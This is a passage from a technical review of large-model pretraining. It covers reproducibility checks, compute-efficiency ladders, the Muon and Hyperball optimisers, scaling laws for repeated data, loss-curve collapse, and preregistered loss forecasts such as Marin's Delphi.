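- The network connects the chips in the same pattern every time, so that sums across chips also keep their order.

After a restart, the software recomputes some earlier steps and compares their losses with the recorded ones. Microsoft AI also keeps a set of reference configurations and checks that each new version of the software reproduces their losses, gradient sizes and weight checksums exactly. A change to the numerical code may legitimately alter these results, but the engineers then know when this happens.

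Foreman's team runs a similar test for 50 steps each time it merges updates from the open-source library it builds on, which it did 46 times in seven weeks. If the loss, gradient size or peak memory use differs from the baseline, the team searches the updates for the one responsible. The test takes little compute, but it is too short to catch slow failures like the 4-bit divergence after 300 billion tokens.

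Exact reproducibility makes training slower. Microsoft AI turned off a network feature that speeds up sums across chips, and it had to write its own attention code because the reproducible version then available was inefficient on its GPUs. Its code made each step about 6% faster, and a later reproducible version gave a further 14%. The company accepts some loss of speed for easier debugging but doesn't report the total loss.

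Guarding against silent corruption takes extra computation. Xia and colleagues recompute the queries and keys, monitor the size of other layers' outputs and rescale gradients to make bit flips less harmful, which adds 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time. Ma and colleagues suggest keeping one extra copy of the model that repeats a different worker's calculation at each step. In the Gemini 2.5 run, about 4.5% of all computed steps were replays or rollbacks for debugging.

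A reproducible run can still be wrong. A test for identical results would have missed SmolLM3's repeated seeds, because the same mistake would have occurred every time. Microsoft's guarantee also holds only for a fixed arrangement of hardware, so engineers can't expect identical numbers on one chip and on thousands. To catch errors that depend on the arrangement, they can train the same small model with the work split in different ways and check that the losses agree within normal run-to-run variation.

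## Optimisers and other improvements that may not survive scaling, 2024 to 2026

Developers keep changing their training recipes, and they have to judge most changes on small models. A new optimiser, architecture or data filter may lower the loss at 500 million parameters but have no effect at 50 billion, while other changes help only in large runs. A scaling law fitted to the old recipe gives engineers a baseline for measuring a change's gain at several sizes, but it can't by itself predict whether the change will help in a large run.

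### Gains measured in compute

Developers usually express a gain as compute efficiency, which is the compute the old recipe would need to reach the same loss, divided by the compute the new recipe used. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, gives the calculation. Engineers fit the curve L = aC^b + c to a ladder of baseline models and solve it for compute. If a changed recipe reaches loss L with compute C, its efficiency is

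CE = (1/C) × [(L − c)/a]^(1/b).

The invented curve from the first section has a floor of 1.7 nats and an excess loss that falls by 30% for each tenfold increase in compute. The baseline reaches 2.249 nats at 10^21 FLOPs. If a new optimiser reaches 2.229 nats with the same compute, its excess loss is 0.529 nats instead of 0.549. The baseline would need 1.27 × 10^21 FLOPs to match it, so the new optimiser's compute efficiency is 1.27.

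| Compute (FLOPs) | Baseline loss (nats) | Efficiency of a change that lowers loss by 0.02 | Loss reduction if efficiency is 1.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 3.300 | 1.08 | 0.058 |
| 10^21 | 2.249 | 1.27 | 0.020 |
| 10^24 | 1.888 | 2.07 | 0.007 |

The same drop in loss is worth more compute in a large run than in a small one, as with the loss gaps from low-precision training. A change that saves the same share of compute at every model size lowers the loss by less as models grow, so a narrowing gap between two loss curves doesn't prove that the gain is fading.

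Whether efficiency stays constant depends on the exponent. If the new recipe's excess loss follows a′C^b′ with the same floor, its efficiency is

CE = (a′/a)^(1/b) × C^(b′/b − 1).

A change that lowers only the amplitude of the scaling law gives the same efficiency gain at every scale. If it also makes the exponent even slightly more negative, the gain grows with scale. Moving b from −0.155 to −0.170 nearly doubles the efficiency over a thousandfold increase in compute, and an equal shift in the other direction would nearly halve it. Differences that small are hard to measure on a short ladder.

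### The Beam and MAI ladders

Reflection and Microsoft AI have both described ladders they used to decide what went into a large model. Both final models are mixtures of experts, so the table gives the active parameters, those used to process any one token.

| | Beam | MAI-Thinking-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters, final model | 23.4 billion | 35 billion |
| Active parameters, ladder | about 0.3 to 6 billion | 0.4 to 36 billion |
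| Training tokens, main run | 23.8 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Tokens per active parameter | about 1,020 | about 860 |
| Optimiser, main run | AdamC | AdamW |

Each company keeps the ratio of width to depth nearly constant along its ladder, and the number of tokens per active parameter constant within a test. Reflection accepts a change if it reliably raises compute efficiency across the sizes without harming stability or benchmark results. It treats efficiency gains below 5% as noise from seeds and sampling. On the invented curve, a 5% gain lowers the loss by about 0.004 nats at 10^21 FLOPs. Models with fewer than 0.5 billion active parameters gave Reflection little useful signal.

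To keep every run near its best settings, Reflection fitted a law for learning rate and weight decay to sweeps on its smaller models. It took the dependence on training length from Bjorck and colleagues and used the square-root rule for batch size, so it only had to estimate a constant and the effect of model size for each setting.

Improvements can also interfere with each other. Ten changes that each give a 5% gain would give 63% together if their effects multiplied, but the total could be smaller if two of them fix the same weakness. Reflection periodically tested many accepted changes together by training the next-largest model in the ladder with them. If the result matched the projection, the combined recipe became the new baseline. The company reports that the final model, at the end of a curve spanning four orders of magnitude in compute, performed as predicted.

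Microsoft AI uses the same ratio, which it calls efficiency gain, and sometimes calculates it from training time instead of FLOPs. Switching between the two can reverse a design decision. MAI-Thinking-1 has expert layers in every other block. An alternative with experts in every block, including one that all tokens share, had an efficiency gain of 1.03 in FLOPs but 0.82 in training time, because it ran more slowly on Microsoft's chips. The company kept the alternating layout.

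Microsoft AI tests most architecture changes on its ladder of model sizes at 100 to 200 tokens per parameter, but its main runs use 500 to 1,000. A change whose gain fades with longer training could therefore pass these tests at every model size.

### Muon

The optimiser Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, has been the main test of whether gains in small models persist in larger ones. It treats a layer's weights as a matrix and evens out the update across directions, whereas AdamW adjusts each weight separately.

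For each weight matrix, Muon keeps a running average M of recent gradients, known as momentum. Any matrix can be written as

M = UΣVᵀ,

where U and V describe directions and Σ holds the singular values, the factors by which M stretches each of them. Muon drops Σ and applies

W ← W − ηUVᵀ.

Muon orthogonalises the momentum matrix M. If M has singular values of 10 and 0.1, an ordinary gradient step moves the weights 100 times further in one direction than in the other, while Muon moves them equally far in both.

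Calculating U and V exactly at every step would be slow, so Muon multiplies the matrix by itself in a fixed pattern that pushes all the singular values towards 1. In the simplest version, each round turns a singular value s into 1.5s − 0.5s³, so 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. Muon uses five rounds of a faster formula. AdamW updates the embeddings and the output layer.

Because UVᵀ can't lengthen any vector, a Muon step changes a layer's output by at most η times the length of its input. Adam has no such limit, so muP divides Adam's learning rate by the width. With Muon, a square hidden matrix can keep the same learning rate at every width, and for other shapes muP multiplies the rate by √(outputs/inputs).

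With weight decay, Muon's bound on each update also bounds the weights. At learning rate η and weight decay λ, each step shrinks the weight matrix W by a fraction ηλ and adds a matrix whose largest singular value is η. W's largest singular value therefore can't settle above 1/λ, which is 10 for a decay of 0.1. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* shows that Muon with weight decay implicitly solves an optimisation problem with a limit on W's largest singular value.

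### Do Muon's gains shrink?

Several groups had claimed that new optimisers trained language models twice as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, suspected that the AdamW runs in these comparisons were badly tuned. They took a GPT-3 recipe that many of the papers had copied for a 100-million-parameter model and made AdamW up to twice as fast by changing only the learning rate.

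They then compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on one to eight times the compute-optimal amount of data. For each optimiser they varied one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003 nats, and repeated this until no change did. After tuning at several sizes, they retuned only the settings whose best values shifted with scale, and extrapolated those to 1.2 billion parameters. A full search for AdamW at that size lowered the loss by at most 0.003 nats compared with the extrapolated settings.

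No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, measured by the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss. The best ones all worked on whole matrices. They included Muon and SOAP, the second of which runs Adam in a rotated set of directions derived from past gradients. But the speedup from Muon and SOAP fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, where Muon averaged 67.0% on benchmarks and AdamW 67.2%. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

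In reply, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, argued that the gains last if the settings change correctly with model size. They tuned each optimiser thoroughly at 190 million parameters and scaled up to 1.4 billion. They used muP to set the learning rate, and scaled the fraction of the weights that weight decay removes at each step as 1/width. Muon, SOAP and a related method, Shampoo, all stayed close to 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW. Their advantage quickly disappeared when the settings were kept the same as the models grew. When they scaled both Muon's learning rate and its weight decay as 1/width, which works well for AdamW, Muon's efficiency at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1 times that of AdamW.

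The two studies disagree about a small difference in loss. Qiu and colleagues point out that if loss scales as compute to the power −0.05, a 2% change in loss corresponds to a 40% change in compute. By the same reasoning, efficiencies of 1.1 and 1.4 differ by only about 1.2% in loss.

Weight decay probably explains part of the gap. Wen and colleagues had classed weight decay as sensitive to scale for AdamW but not for Muon, so they kept Muon's value fixed in the larger models. Both optimisers shrink the weights by a fraction ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. Under muP, AdamW's learning rate falls as the model widens, so a constant λ gives roughly the right shrinkage. Muon's learning rate for hidden layers doesn't fall, so a constant λ becomes too strong. The studies also used different data and batch sizes, and Qiu's team tested only compute-optimal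 training, so weight decay may not explain the whole gap.

Qiu's result is encouraging for developers who scale settings by rule, but the largest model tested was only about seven times the size of the smallest. Both studies also show that developers using a ladder can reject a good optimiser because its settings scale badly, since the loss curve looks the same as when the method itself stops helping.

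### Holding the size of the weights fixed

A follow-up paper, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), again found that Muon's advantage was only about 10% at 1.2 billion parameters with ordinary weight decay. Their solution was to remove weight decay from the main matrices.

The idea relies on normalisation. If a normalisation layer follows a weight matrix, doubling every weight leaves the network's output unchanged. If we treat the matrix's entries as one long vector, only the vector's direction matters. Weight decay helps because it shortens this vector, and a given update turns a short vector further than a long one. Keeping the weights small has no benefit in itself. As the section on width explained, updates and decay eventually balance, and the relative change per step then depends on √(ηλ).

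Hyperball sets that change directly. Thinking Machines' *Modular Manifolds* describes Muon as a way of normalising updates, and notes that normalising the weights as well is less common. Hyperball does both. For a matrix with initial length R, where length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and an update u from any optimiser, it applies

W ← R × Normalize(W − ηR × Normalize(u)).

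Normalize divides a matrix by its length. Each step moves the weights a distance ηR and then rescales them to length R. If the update is at right angles to the weights, a learning rate of η = 0.01 rotates them by about 0.57 degrees, whatever the width of the layer. The method is called AdamH when the updates come from Adam and MuonH when they come from Muon. Embeddings and normalisation layers still use ordinary Adam, because the size of those parameters does carry information.

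Weight decay has almost no effect in this scheme. It would multiply W by 1 − ηλ before the update, but the final rescaling would undo the shrinkage. W would only turn slightly further, as if the learning rate had been divided by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, this raises the effective learning rate by about 0.1%. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft prove more generally that, to first order, weight decay has no effect on weights kept on a sphere of fixed radius. Developers can therefore omit it for these matrices and need not work out how to scale it.

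At 1.2 billion parameters, MuonH was 20% to 30% more token-efficient than AdamW, and the gap widened with longer training. Across models from 4 to 512 layers, the best learning rate varied by a factor of about 1.4 for the Hyperball optimisers, AdamH and MuonH, compared with 3 for AdamW and 4 for Muon with weight decay. The team tested rates spaced a factor of 1.4 apart, so the Hyperball optimum moved by only one step.

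The gains were less even on a public speed benchmark for a small GPT-2-style model. AdamH needed 4,875 steps, compared with 5,625 for AdamW. MuonH needed 3,325 steps, the same as tuned Muon, and its loss was lower by less than 0.001 nats.

Xiao, Sun and colleagues investigated the source of MuonH's advantage in *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026). MuonH typically starts more slowly than Muon with weight decay but overtakes it later. They recorded how far MuonH turned the weights at each step, then trained ordinary Muon, adjusting its learning rate at every step to match. This reproduced part of MuonH's slow start and strong finish. They conclude that the optimisers differ mainly in how their effective step size changes over time, and that MuonH's updates don't point in an inherently better direction. Decaying the learning rate faster helped MuonH early on but could harm its final result,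 so the schedule still needs care.

If Xiao and colleagues are right, a well-chosen schedule might recover much of Hyperball's gain for ordinary Muon. Hyperball would still be useful for scaling, because the learning rate would keep the same meaning at every size. But it doesn't replace every scaling rule, as Ren and colleagues found that the depth-muP correction is still necessary. The Marin project's Delphi models, trained with AdamH, also use a learning rate that falls as the number of training tokens to the power −0.3, close to the exponent Bjorck's team found for AdamW.

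### Larger runs

There is little evidence above 2 billion parameters. The strongest direct comparison is between two 8-billion-parameter runs in Marin's project, which Wen and colleagues describe in the Hyperball paper. After 159 billion tokens, MuonH's loss was 0.04 nats lower than AdamW's. This contradicts a simple extrapolation in which matrix-based optimisers stop helping at around 7 billion parameters. However, the engineers chose the settings for both runs by hand, so better tuning of either could change the gap.

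Kimi K2 shows that Muon, combined with QK-Clip, can work at a trillion parameters, but we can't tell from a single run how much compute it saved. AdamH was used to train Delphi's 25-billion-parameter model, whose final loss came within 0.2% of a preregistered forecast. This is evidence that training with AdamH is predictable, but it has little bearing on whether AdamH is faster.

Smaller teams have also adopted the method. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a 2-billion-parameter model trained on consumer graphics cards, with MuonH used for the attention and feed-forward matrices. However, Microsoft AI's main run used AdamW, and Reflection's used AdamC, a variant whose weight decay weakens as the learning rate falls. Large developers haven't settled on one optimiser, and the published evidence doesn't yet give them a reason to.

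### Gains that grow with scale

The advantage of an architectural change can grow with scale, the opposite of what the 2025 comparison found for Muon. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, and found that their compute-optimal scaling laws had different exponents, so the transformer's advantage keeps growing with compute. Most of the other innovations in the study barely changed the exponent.

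This supports the use of ladders, because if most changes only lower the amplitude of the loss curve, their efficiency measured on small models should carry over to larger ones. But experiments on small models can miss a shift of one or two hundredths in the exponent, and the calculation at the start of this section shows how much such a shift matters after three orders of magnitude.

When efficiency depends on scale, a figure for algorithmic progress is incomplete without the compute at which it was measured. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOPs in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. If the old algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOPs to match the 2026 model, the gain at 3 × 10^25 FLOPs is about 3.3. If the company instead used the 2026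 algorithms to train a smaller model with 10^25 FLOPs, and the old algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match it, the gain at 10^25 FLOPs is 2.5. A developer choosing a recipe for its next large run needs the gain at that run's compute, which it can only extrapolate.

In mixture-of-experts models, the gains from adding experts have persisted as models grew. Microsoft AI trained a series of increasingly large models for each of three designs, with 256, 512 and 1,024 experts per layer. Each token used eight experts in all three designs. More experts gave consistent gains, but the company chose 512 to balance model quality against training and inference efficiency.

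### Repeated data

Data poses a different problem for a ladder, because large runs repeat text that small runs would use only once. Beam's 23.8 trillion training tokens came from 13.7 trillion unique ones. Training MAI-Thinking-1 took more than five passes over its mathematics data on average, and Microsoft AI limited each dataset to at most eight passes while searching for the mixture. A small run on the same data would never run out of good text, so it would overstate the value of a small, excellent source for a large run.

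Engineers can make a small test run repeat its data as often as the main run does by shrinking the dataset in proportion to the run's length. Reflection calls this data-limited subsampling, and Microsoft AI also downsamples its sources in ladder tests. Beam's main run used 8.4 trillion tokens of code drawn from 3.6 trillion unique ones, so it made 2.3 passes over them. A ladder run a hundredth as long needs 84 billion tokens of code, which could all be unique. Subsampling limits it to 36 billion unique tokens, so it also makes 2.3 passes.

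Matching the number of passes doesn't guarantee the same effect, since a repeated token may be worth less to a large model than to a small one. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, measured this by training models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on repeated text. They extended the Chinchilla formula to

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β,

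where D is the number of unique tokens, D′ the number of repeated ones, and η (here no longer the learning rate) the worth of a repeated token relative to a fresh one. If r = D′/D is the number of extra passes, the extra passes together are worth

ηr = R(1 − e^(−r/R))

passes of fresh text. However long training continues, this never exceeds the ceiling R. An earlier law by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues treated the ceiling as a constant. Qin and colleagues found that it falls as models grow and as the data becomes more plentiful, approximately as

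R ∝ (D/N)^(−0.42) × N^(−0.41).

With the team's fitted constants and 20 unique tokens per parameter, three extra passes over the data help as much as 2.3 passes' worth of fresh data at 300 million parameters, 1.6 at 3 billion and 0.8 at 30 billion. The two larger sizes lie well outside the fitted range, and the exponents have wide confidence intervals. The team concludes that the common advice to make about four passes suits only models of around 3 billion parameters with a compute-optimal amount of data. If the trend holds, the small models in a ladder with subsampling will still make heavily repeated sources look more useful than they would be for larger models, but developers can see the benefit shrink as the models grow.

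Repetition may even raise the loss, which cannot happen in the formula used by Qin's team. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, add an overfitting term, cN^γ/D^δ, which grows with model size and shrinks with the amount of unique data. For a fixed dataset, their formula has a best model size, and models beyond that point end with a worse loss even with unlimited training. In 16 of 18 tests that left out the runs with the most compute or the most unique data, it predicted the missing losses better than five other formulas. Their own multi-epoch experiments used small models and datasets, so it is unclear how soon a large language model would reach that point.

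Microsoft AI saw a related failure in an earlier generation of models. It compared two data mixtures, one with about 50% code and one with much more science and technology text. The science-heavy mixture gave a lower loss on held-out science text in small models, as expected. The company then trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mixture for about 20 trillion tokens. Midway through training, the code-heavy model overtook the science-heavy one on the same science text.

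The engineers traced the reversal to two sources of good science text that contained many near-duplicates. The two sources made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mixture and 0.3% of the other mixture. Microsoft AI suspects that they helped small models but lacked the variety a larger model needed. This explanation fits the measurements of Qin's team, but the company doesn't report a run without the two sources, which would have tested it directly. Subsampling by source wouldn't necessarily catch the problem, because near-duplicates count as unique tokens.

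Reflection found a milder version of the same trend when choosing how much English web text to keep. It sorted the text into twenty quality tiers of equal size and tested how many of the top tiers to use. Keeping fewer tiers raises the average quality but means repeating the text more often. The best choice was the top three tiers at the smallest scale and the top six at the largest. Reflection kept the top nine for the main run because it would be much longer than any test run.

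## Predicting whole loss curves and registering forecasts, 2025 to 2026

Researchers usually fit a scaling law to the final loss of each training run, although training software records the loss thousands of times along the way. In 2025, researchers found that the whole loss curves of well-tuned models follow a pattern that holds across sizes, and that departures from it can reveal faults that the final losses don't show. Some developers have also begun to publish forecasts before a large run finishes, so that outsiders can check them. The open-source project Marin has done this for three models.

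### Curves that coincide

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, compared the training curves of different-sized models after rescaling both axes. Let L(t, p) be the loss of a model with p parameters after t tokens, t* the number of tokens in its full run, and L₀ the irreducible loss. The normalised curve is

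ℓ(x, p) = [L(xt*, p) − L₀] / [L(t*, p) − L₀],

where x is the fraction of the run completed. A value of 1.5 means that the excess loss is still 50% above its final value. Every curve must end at 1, but the curves also agreed closely before the end, whatever the size of the model. The team calls this agreement collapse, a term from statistical physics.

The team trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters to predict either small generated images piece by piece or the next move in a chess game. They also trained simpler networks on an artificial regression task. They made the models larger mainly by widening them and set the learning rates with muP.

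Collapse requires every model to train for the compute-optimal number of tokens, or for the same multiple of it. To see why, suppose that the loss during training follows a formula like Chinchilla's:

L = L₀ + at^(−μ) + bp^(−ν).

At the compute-optimal length, the data penalty at^(−μ) and the size penalty bp^(−ν) stay in the fixed ratio r = ν/μ. Substituting this into the normalised curve gives

ℓ(x) = (rx^(−μ) + 1) / (r + 1),

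which no longer depends on p. With the exponents that Besiroglu and colleagues found when they refitted Chinchilla's data, r is 0.95. The excess loss would then be 64% above its final value after a tenth of the run and 14% above it at the halfway point, for a model of any size. A model trained on ten times the compute-optimal number of tokens would have a ratio of 0.41, and its excess loss at halfway would be only 8% above the final value. A ladder that mixes the two kinds of run has no common curve.

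The estimate of the irreducible loss, L₀, also has to be roughly right. If it is too low, some irreducible loss remains in both the numerator and the denominator, and it makes up a larger share of each for a large model than for a small one. In the image experiments, the curves no longer collapsed when L₀ was set far from its fitted value.

### Learning-rate decay and noise

This derivation applies to training at a constant learning rate. Curves from runs with a decaying rate don't follow a sum of power laws, yet they collapsed even more tightly. Qiu and colleagues compared the spread of the normalised curves across model sizes with the spread of a single model's excess loss across random seeds. The two were about equal at a constant learning rate. When the rate decayed to zero, the spread across sizes fell below the spread across seeds, in some cases for the last half of training.

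Different models agree better than repeated runs of the same model because the normalisation divides each curve by its own final value. A run that ends with an unusually high loss was probably also high shortly before the end, so the division removes much of the error. As the learning rate falls, the run picks up less new noise, and the current loss predicts the final loss better. In the team's model of gradient noise, the spread is proportional to √(η(1 − τ)), where η is the current learning rate and τ is the share of the run completed, counting each step in proportion to its learning rate.

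### Finding faults and stopping runs early

Because the noise is low, small faults in the training set-up are visible. When Qiu and colleagues replaced muP with the same learning rate at every width in the simpler networks, the normalised curves separated, even among small models whose final losses were almost the same as under muP. In the chess experiments, the best number of training tokens grew as p^1.02. Making the number of tokens grow as p^1.2 instead shifted the larger models' curves downwards, although the scaling law became only slightly worse. Checking the whole curve as well as the final loss is useful because, as Kaplan's early results showed, a faulty set-up can easily produce a straight line of final losses.

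The normalisation also hides any fault that raises the excess loss by the same percentage throughout a run, because that percentage cancels and leaves the normalised curve unchanged. Engineers would need a forecast of the final loss to notice the problem.

Developers of production language models change many settings at once as models grow, unlike in these experiments. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling with Collapse*, tested families of language models in which width, depth, learning rate, batch size and weight decay all changed together. The curves collapsed when the optimiser settings were optimal for the amount of training data, according to recent fitted laws. The team therefore regards collapse as a sign of compute-efficient training, and used it to develop a family of models called Celerity.

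Bergsma and colleagues also used departures from the common curve to detect training faults early. The final loss in the denominator isn't known until a run ends, so during the run engineers have to estimate it or compare only the shape of the completed part.

They also used the common curve to stop tuning runs early. If the curve is at 1.14 halfway through training and a run's excess loss is then 0.57 nats, its final excess loss should be about 0.57/1.14 = 0.50. A developer can drop a weak candidate at that point and save half its compute. But this assumes the candidate follows the common curve, and a run with poor settings may not. In the ArchSpace experiments, low learning rates looked best until the final decay, so keeping only the run with the lowest loss so far could discard the one that would have finished lowest.

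### The Delphi forecast

Marin released Delphi in 2026 as an open test of forecasting. It consists of a recipe that turns a compute budget into a model configuration, a set of models trained with that recipe, and a scaling law fitted to the smaller models to predict the larger ones. Marin also released the checkpoints and the code that reproduces the training data, so other researchers can repeat the fit.

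All the models share the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3, including query-key normalisation. The learning rate rises over the first 10% of training, stays constant, and falls to zero over the last 20%. The data is a fixed mixture of web text, code and mathematical writing. The optimiser is AdamH, so the recipe needs no weight decay. The other settings start from these reference values:

| Setting | Reference value |
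|---|---|
| Batch size, B₀ | 64 |
| Token horizon, T₀ | 2.5 billion tokens |
| Learning rate for AdamH, η₀ | 0.00630 |
| Learning rate for parameters under ordinary Adam | 0.000656 |
| Adam's ε₀ | 1.85 × 10^-8 |

A transfer rule in the style of Complete(d)P, Apple's extension of CompleteP, adjusts these values for each model. For a run of T tokens, it includes a learning-rate correction of

(T₀/T)^0.3.

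A run of 7 billion tokens has a factor of 0.74, and the largest Delphi run, with 628 billion tokens, has a factor of 0.19. The learning rate didn't necessarily fall that far, because larger batches work better with higher rates. The largest run used about 8.4 million tokens per batch, compared with 131,000 in one of the runs at 3 × 10^20 FLOPs.

Marin fitted the forecast to runs with compute budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOPs. At each budget, it trained models of several sizes, including some far from the best balance of parameters and tokens. One model at the top budget had 6.7 billion parameters but was trained on only 7 billion tokens. The target was a run of 10^23 FLOPs, over 300 times the largest budget in the fit. The model for that run had 25 billion parameters, 51 layers and a width of 5,376, and Marin trained it on about 25 tokens per parameter. Its final loss came within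 0.2% of the preregistered forecast. Losses at this scale are a little above 2 nats, so the error was about 0.005 nats.

OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 spanned a much larger gap than Delphi's, but outsiders couldn't check it, so Delphi is better evidence that forecasting works. However, Delphi covers only runs near the compute-optimal length, whereas Beam and MAI-Thinking-1 trained on more than 800 tokens per active parameter.

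### Forecasts for mixture-of-experts models

In spring 2026 Marin began training a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, using the same 10^23 FLOPs as the largest Delphi model. Marin's preregistered forecast for the loss was 2.252 (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, reports that the final loss was within 1% of the forecast.

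On the invented loss curve from the first section, a 1% error at this loss corresponds to about 30% of the compute, and a 0.2% error to about 5%. A 1% error hardly affects the case for using experts, because Hall puts their speedup over the dense Delphi recipe at 6.7 times in theory and 3.6 times in practice on Google's TPU v4 chips. But it would be far too large for judging a recipe change that saves 5% of the compute.

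Marin's largest run began in August 2026. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a public prediction of the model's score on Paloma, a collection of test texts from many sources. The model has 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active, and the plan was to train it on 18 trillion tokens. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, gives the learning rate for the parameters trained with Adam as

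η = 0.0876 × D^(−0.346) × n^(−0.345) × √B,

where D is the number of training tokens, n the width and B the tokens per batch. For this run it comes to about 0.0008. Most of the weight matrices use MuonH, whose rate is 13/3 times as high. The exponent for training tokens is close to Delphi's −0.3.

Marin forecast the model's whole loss curve by fitting the law L = 1.5 + AC^(−α) to four smaller runs, separately for each stage of training. Fixing the floor at 1.5 leaves only two constants to estimate from the four points. In *Meta Models*, Li and Liu (2026) made a competing forecast with TabPFN, a neural network trained on artificial tables of numbers that can predict the missing entries in a table of past results without further training. On 25 August, they gave it the four smaller runs and the first 3.84% of the large one, and saved its predictions.

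They compared both forecasts with the next 14 measurements, which covered the run up to 14.6% of training. The average error was 0.022 nats for TabPFN and 0.058 for Marin's law. TabPFN had an advantage because its input included the start of the large run. With only the smaller runs as input, its error was 0.079, worse than Marin's law. Hall wrote in September that the run was lining up with predictions, but an average error of 0.058 nats is about 2.5% of the loss at that stage.

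TabPFN predicted a final loss of 2.031 nats, with a 90% interval from 1.850 to 2.455. The interval is too wide to be useful, because its upper end is above the loss of 2.25 already reached after 14.6% of training.

The run finished on 5 November. Dial writes that Marin changed the data mixture during the run and lengthened the text sequences from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 65,000. These changes make the final loss a less direct test of the law. If the smaller runs didn't go through the same changes at the same stages, a gap between forecast and result could come from the data or the sequence length instead of the extrapolation.

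### The same data with different methods

Li and Liu also reanalysed Delphi in October 2026. They used several methods to predict the final Paloma losses of the seven larger runs from the 81 smaller ones. Three of the larger runs used 10^21 FLOPs, three used 10^22 and one used 10^23. The runs within each group of three differed only in random seed.

| Method | Average error (nats) |
|---|---|
| TabPFN, correcting a Chinchilla fit | 0.009 |
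| The Delphi team's forecast | 0.018 |
| TabPFN alone | 0.053 |
| XGBoost, a method based on decision trees | 0.128 |
| Refitted Chinchilla formula | 0.149 |
| NCPL, a language model fine-tuned to predict training results | 0.204 |

The refitted formula did badly by itself but was useful as a baseline. When TabPFN predicted how far each run would differ from the formula's prediction, its error was less than a fifth of what it was without the formula.

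The averages don't show how the two forecasts differed at the largest scale. TabPFN's errors were about 0.005 nats at 10^21 and 10^22 FLOPs but 0.032 at 10^23. If Marin's 0.2% refers to the same loss, the team's error on the largest run, the one a developer would care about most, was about a sixth of TabPFN's. The team's errors on the six smaller runs must then have averaged about 0.02 nats, four times its error at 10^23. Its forecast was good throughout, but its most famous result was probably partly luck.

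In a separate test on the same seven runs, Li and Liu added the first 20% of each run to TabPFN's input. The average error over the rest of the curve fell by 56%, but only four of the seven forecasts improved, so a developer can't rely on this update to improve the forecast for any particular run.

Part of the refitted formula's error may come from its shape. The Chinchilla formula adds the penalties for limited parameters and limited data, so the benefit of a larger model doesn't depend on how much data it sees. Several recent laws instead use

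L = L∞ + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ.

If γ is below 1, the two improvements reinforce each other. Suppose both terms in the brackets are 0.5 and γ is 0.5, so the excess loss is 1 nat. Halving one term lowers it by 0.134 nats, and halving both lowers it by 0.293, which is more than twice as much. Kaplan's joint law for parameters and data already coupled the two in a similar way but had no floor.

*Skaling* (2026) tested the coupled formula on 112 of the highest-compute runs in a public collection, after fitting it only to runs that used less compute. The average error was 0.60%, about a quarter of the additive formula's. The additive formula was worst near the compute-optimal balance, where its error was 3.47%. The coupled formula's error there was 0.88%, and a simple power law in compute, fitted separately at each ratio of tokens to parameters, did slightly better at 0.77%. A developer who has already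 chosen the ratio may therefore need only the power law.

Wang and colleagues got a similar result when they fitted the ArchSpace ladder, which has five budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs. The coupled formula's average error at the best-tuned points was 0.13% for the Qwen3.5 design and 0.11% for the OLMo3 design, compared with 0.48% and 0.62% for the additive formula. The coupled formula has an extra constant, which always helps a formula fit the data it has seen, so its lower errors alone are weak evidence that it is better. But the additive formula was least accurate at the smallest and largest budgets, which suggests that its curve bends the wrong way and would be even less accurate when extrapolated.

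The choice of small runs matters as much as the formula. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) compares combinations of the two on language models and on models that match images with text. Doing this with real training would have taken a great deal of compute, so the benchmark uses TabPFN to imitate training, based on more than a thousand real runs for each kind of model. Each method collects data up to a compute limit and then predicts the lowest loss at 20 times that limit.

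No combination was best in every case. With a fixed grid of model sizes, the Chinchilla formula gave closer predictions, while a plain power law improved more steadily as data accumulated. CARBS, an alternative strategy, uses earlier results to choose each new run. With data from CARBS, the Chinchilla formula was clearly better for the image-text models and the power law was better for the language models. CARBS found good settings quickly but gave poor predictions of the best model size. It concentrated its runs on a narrow region, which can leave too little variety for a reliable fit.

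Because TabPFN generates the benchmark's results, the benchmark can't be used to resolve small differences between methods. For language models, the rank correlation between TabPFN's predictions and real losses was 0.95, which is high enough to separate strong methods from weak ones but not to judge errors of a fraction of a per cent.

### A test in particle physics

In *Predict before you train*, Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026) forecast the loss of transformers that classify jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to 136 points with budgets of up to 3 × 10^18 FLOPs. Each point was the best result of a small sweep over learning rate and seed. They then trained five larger models.

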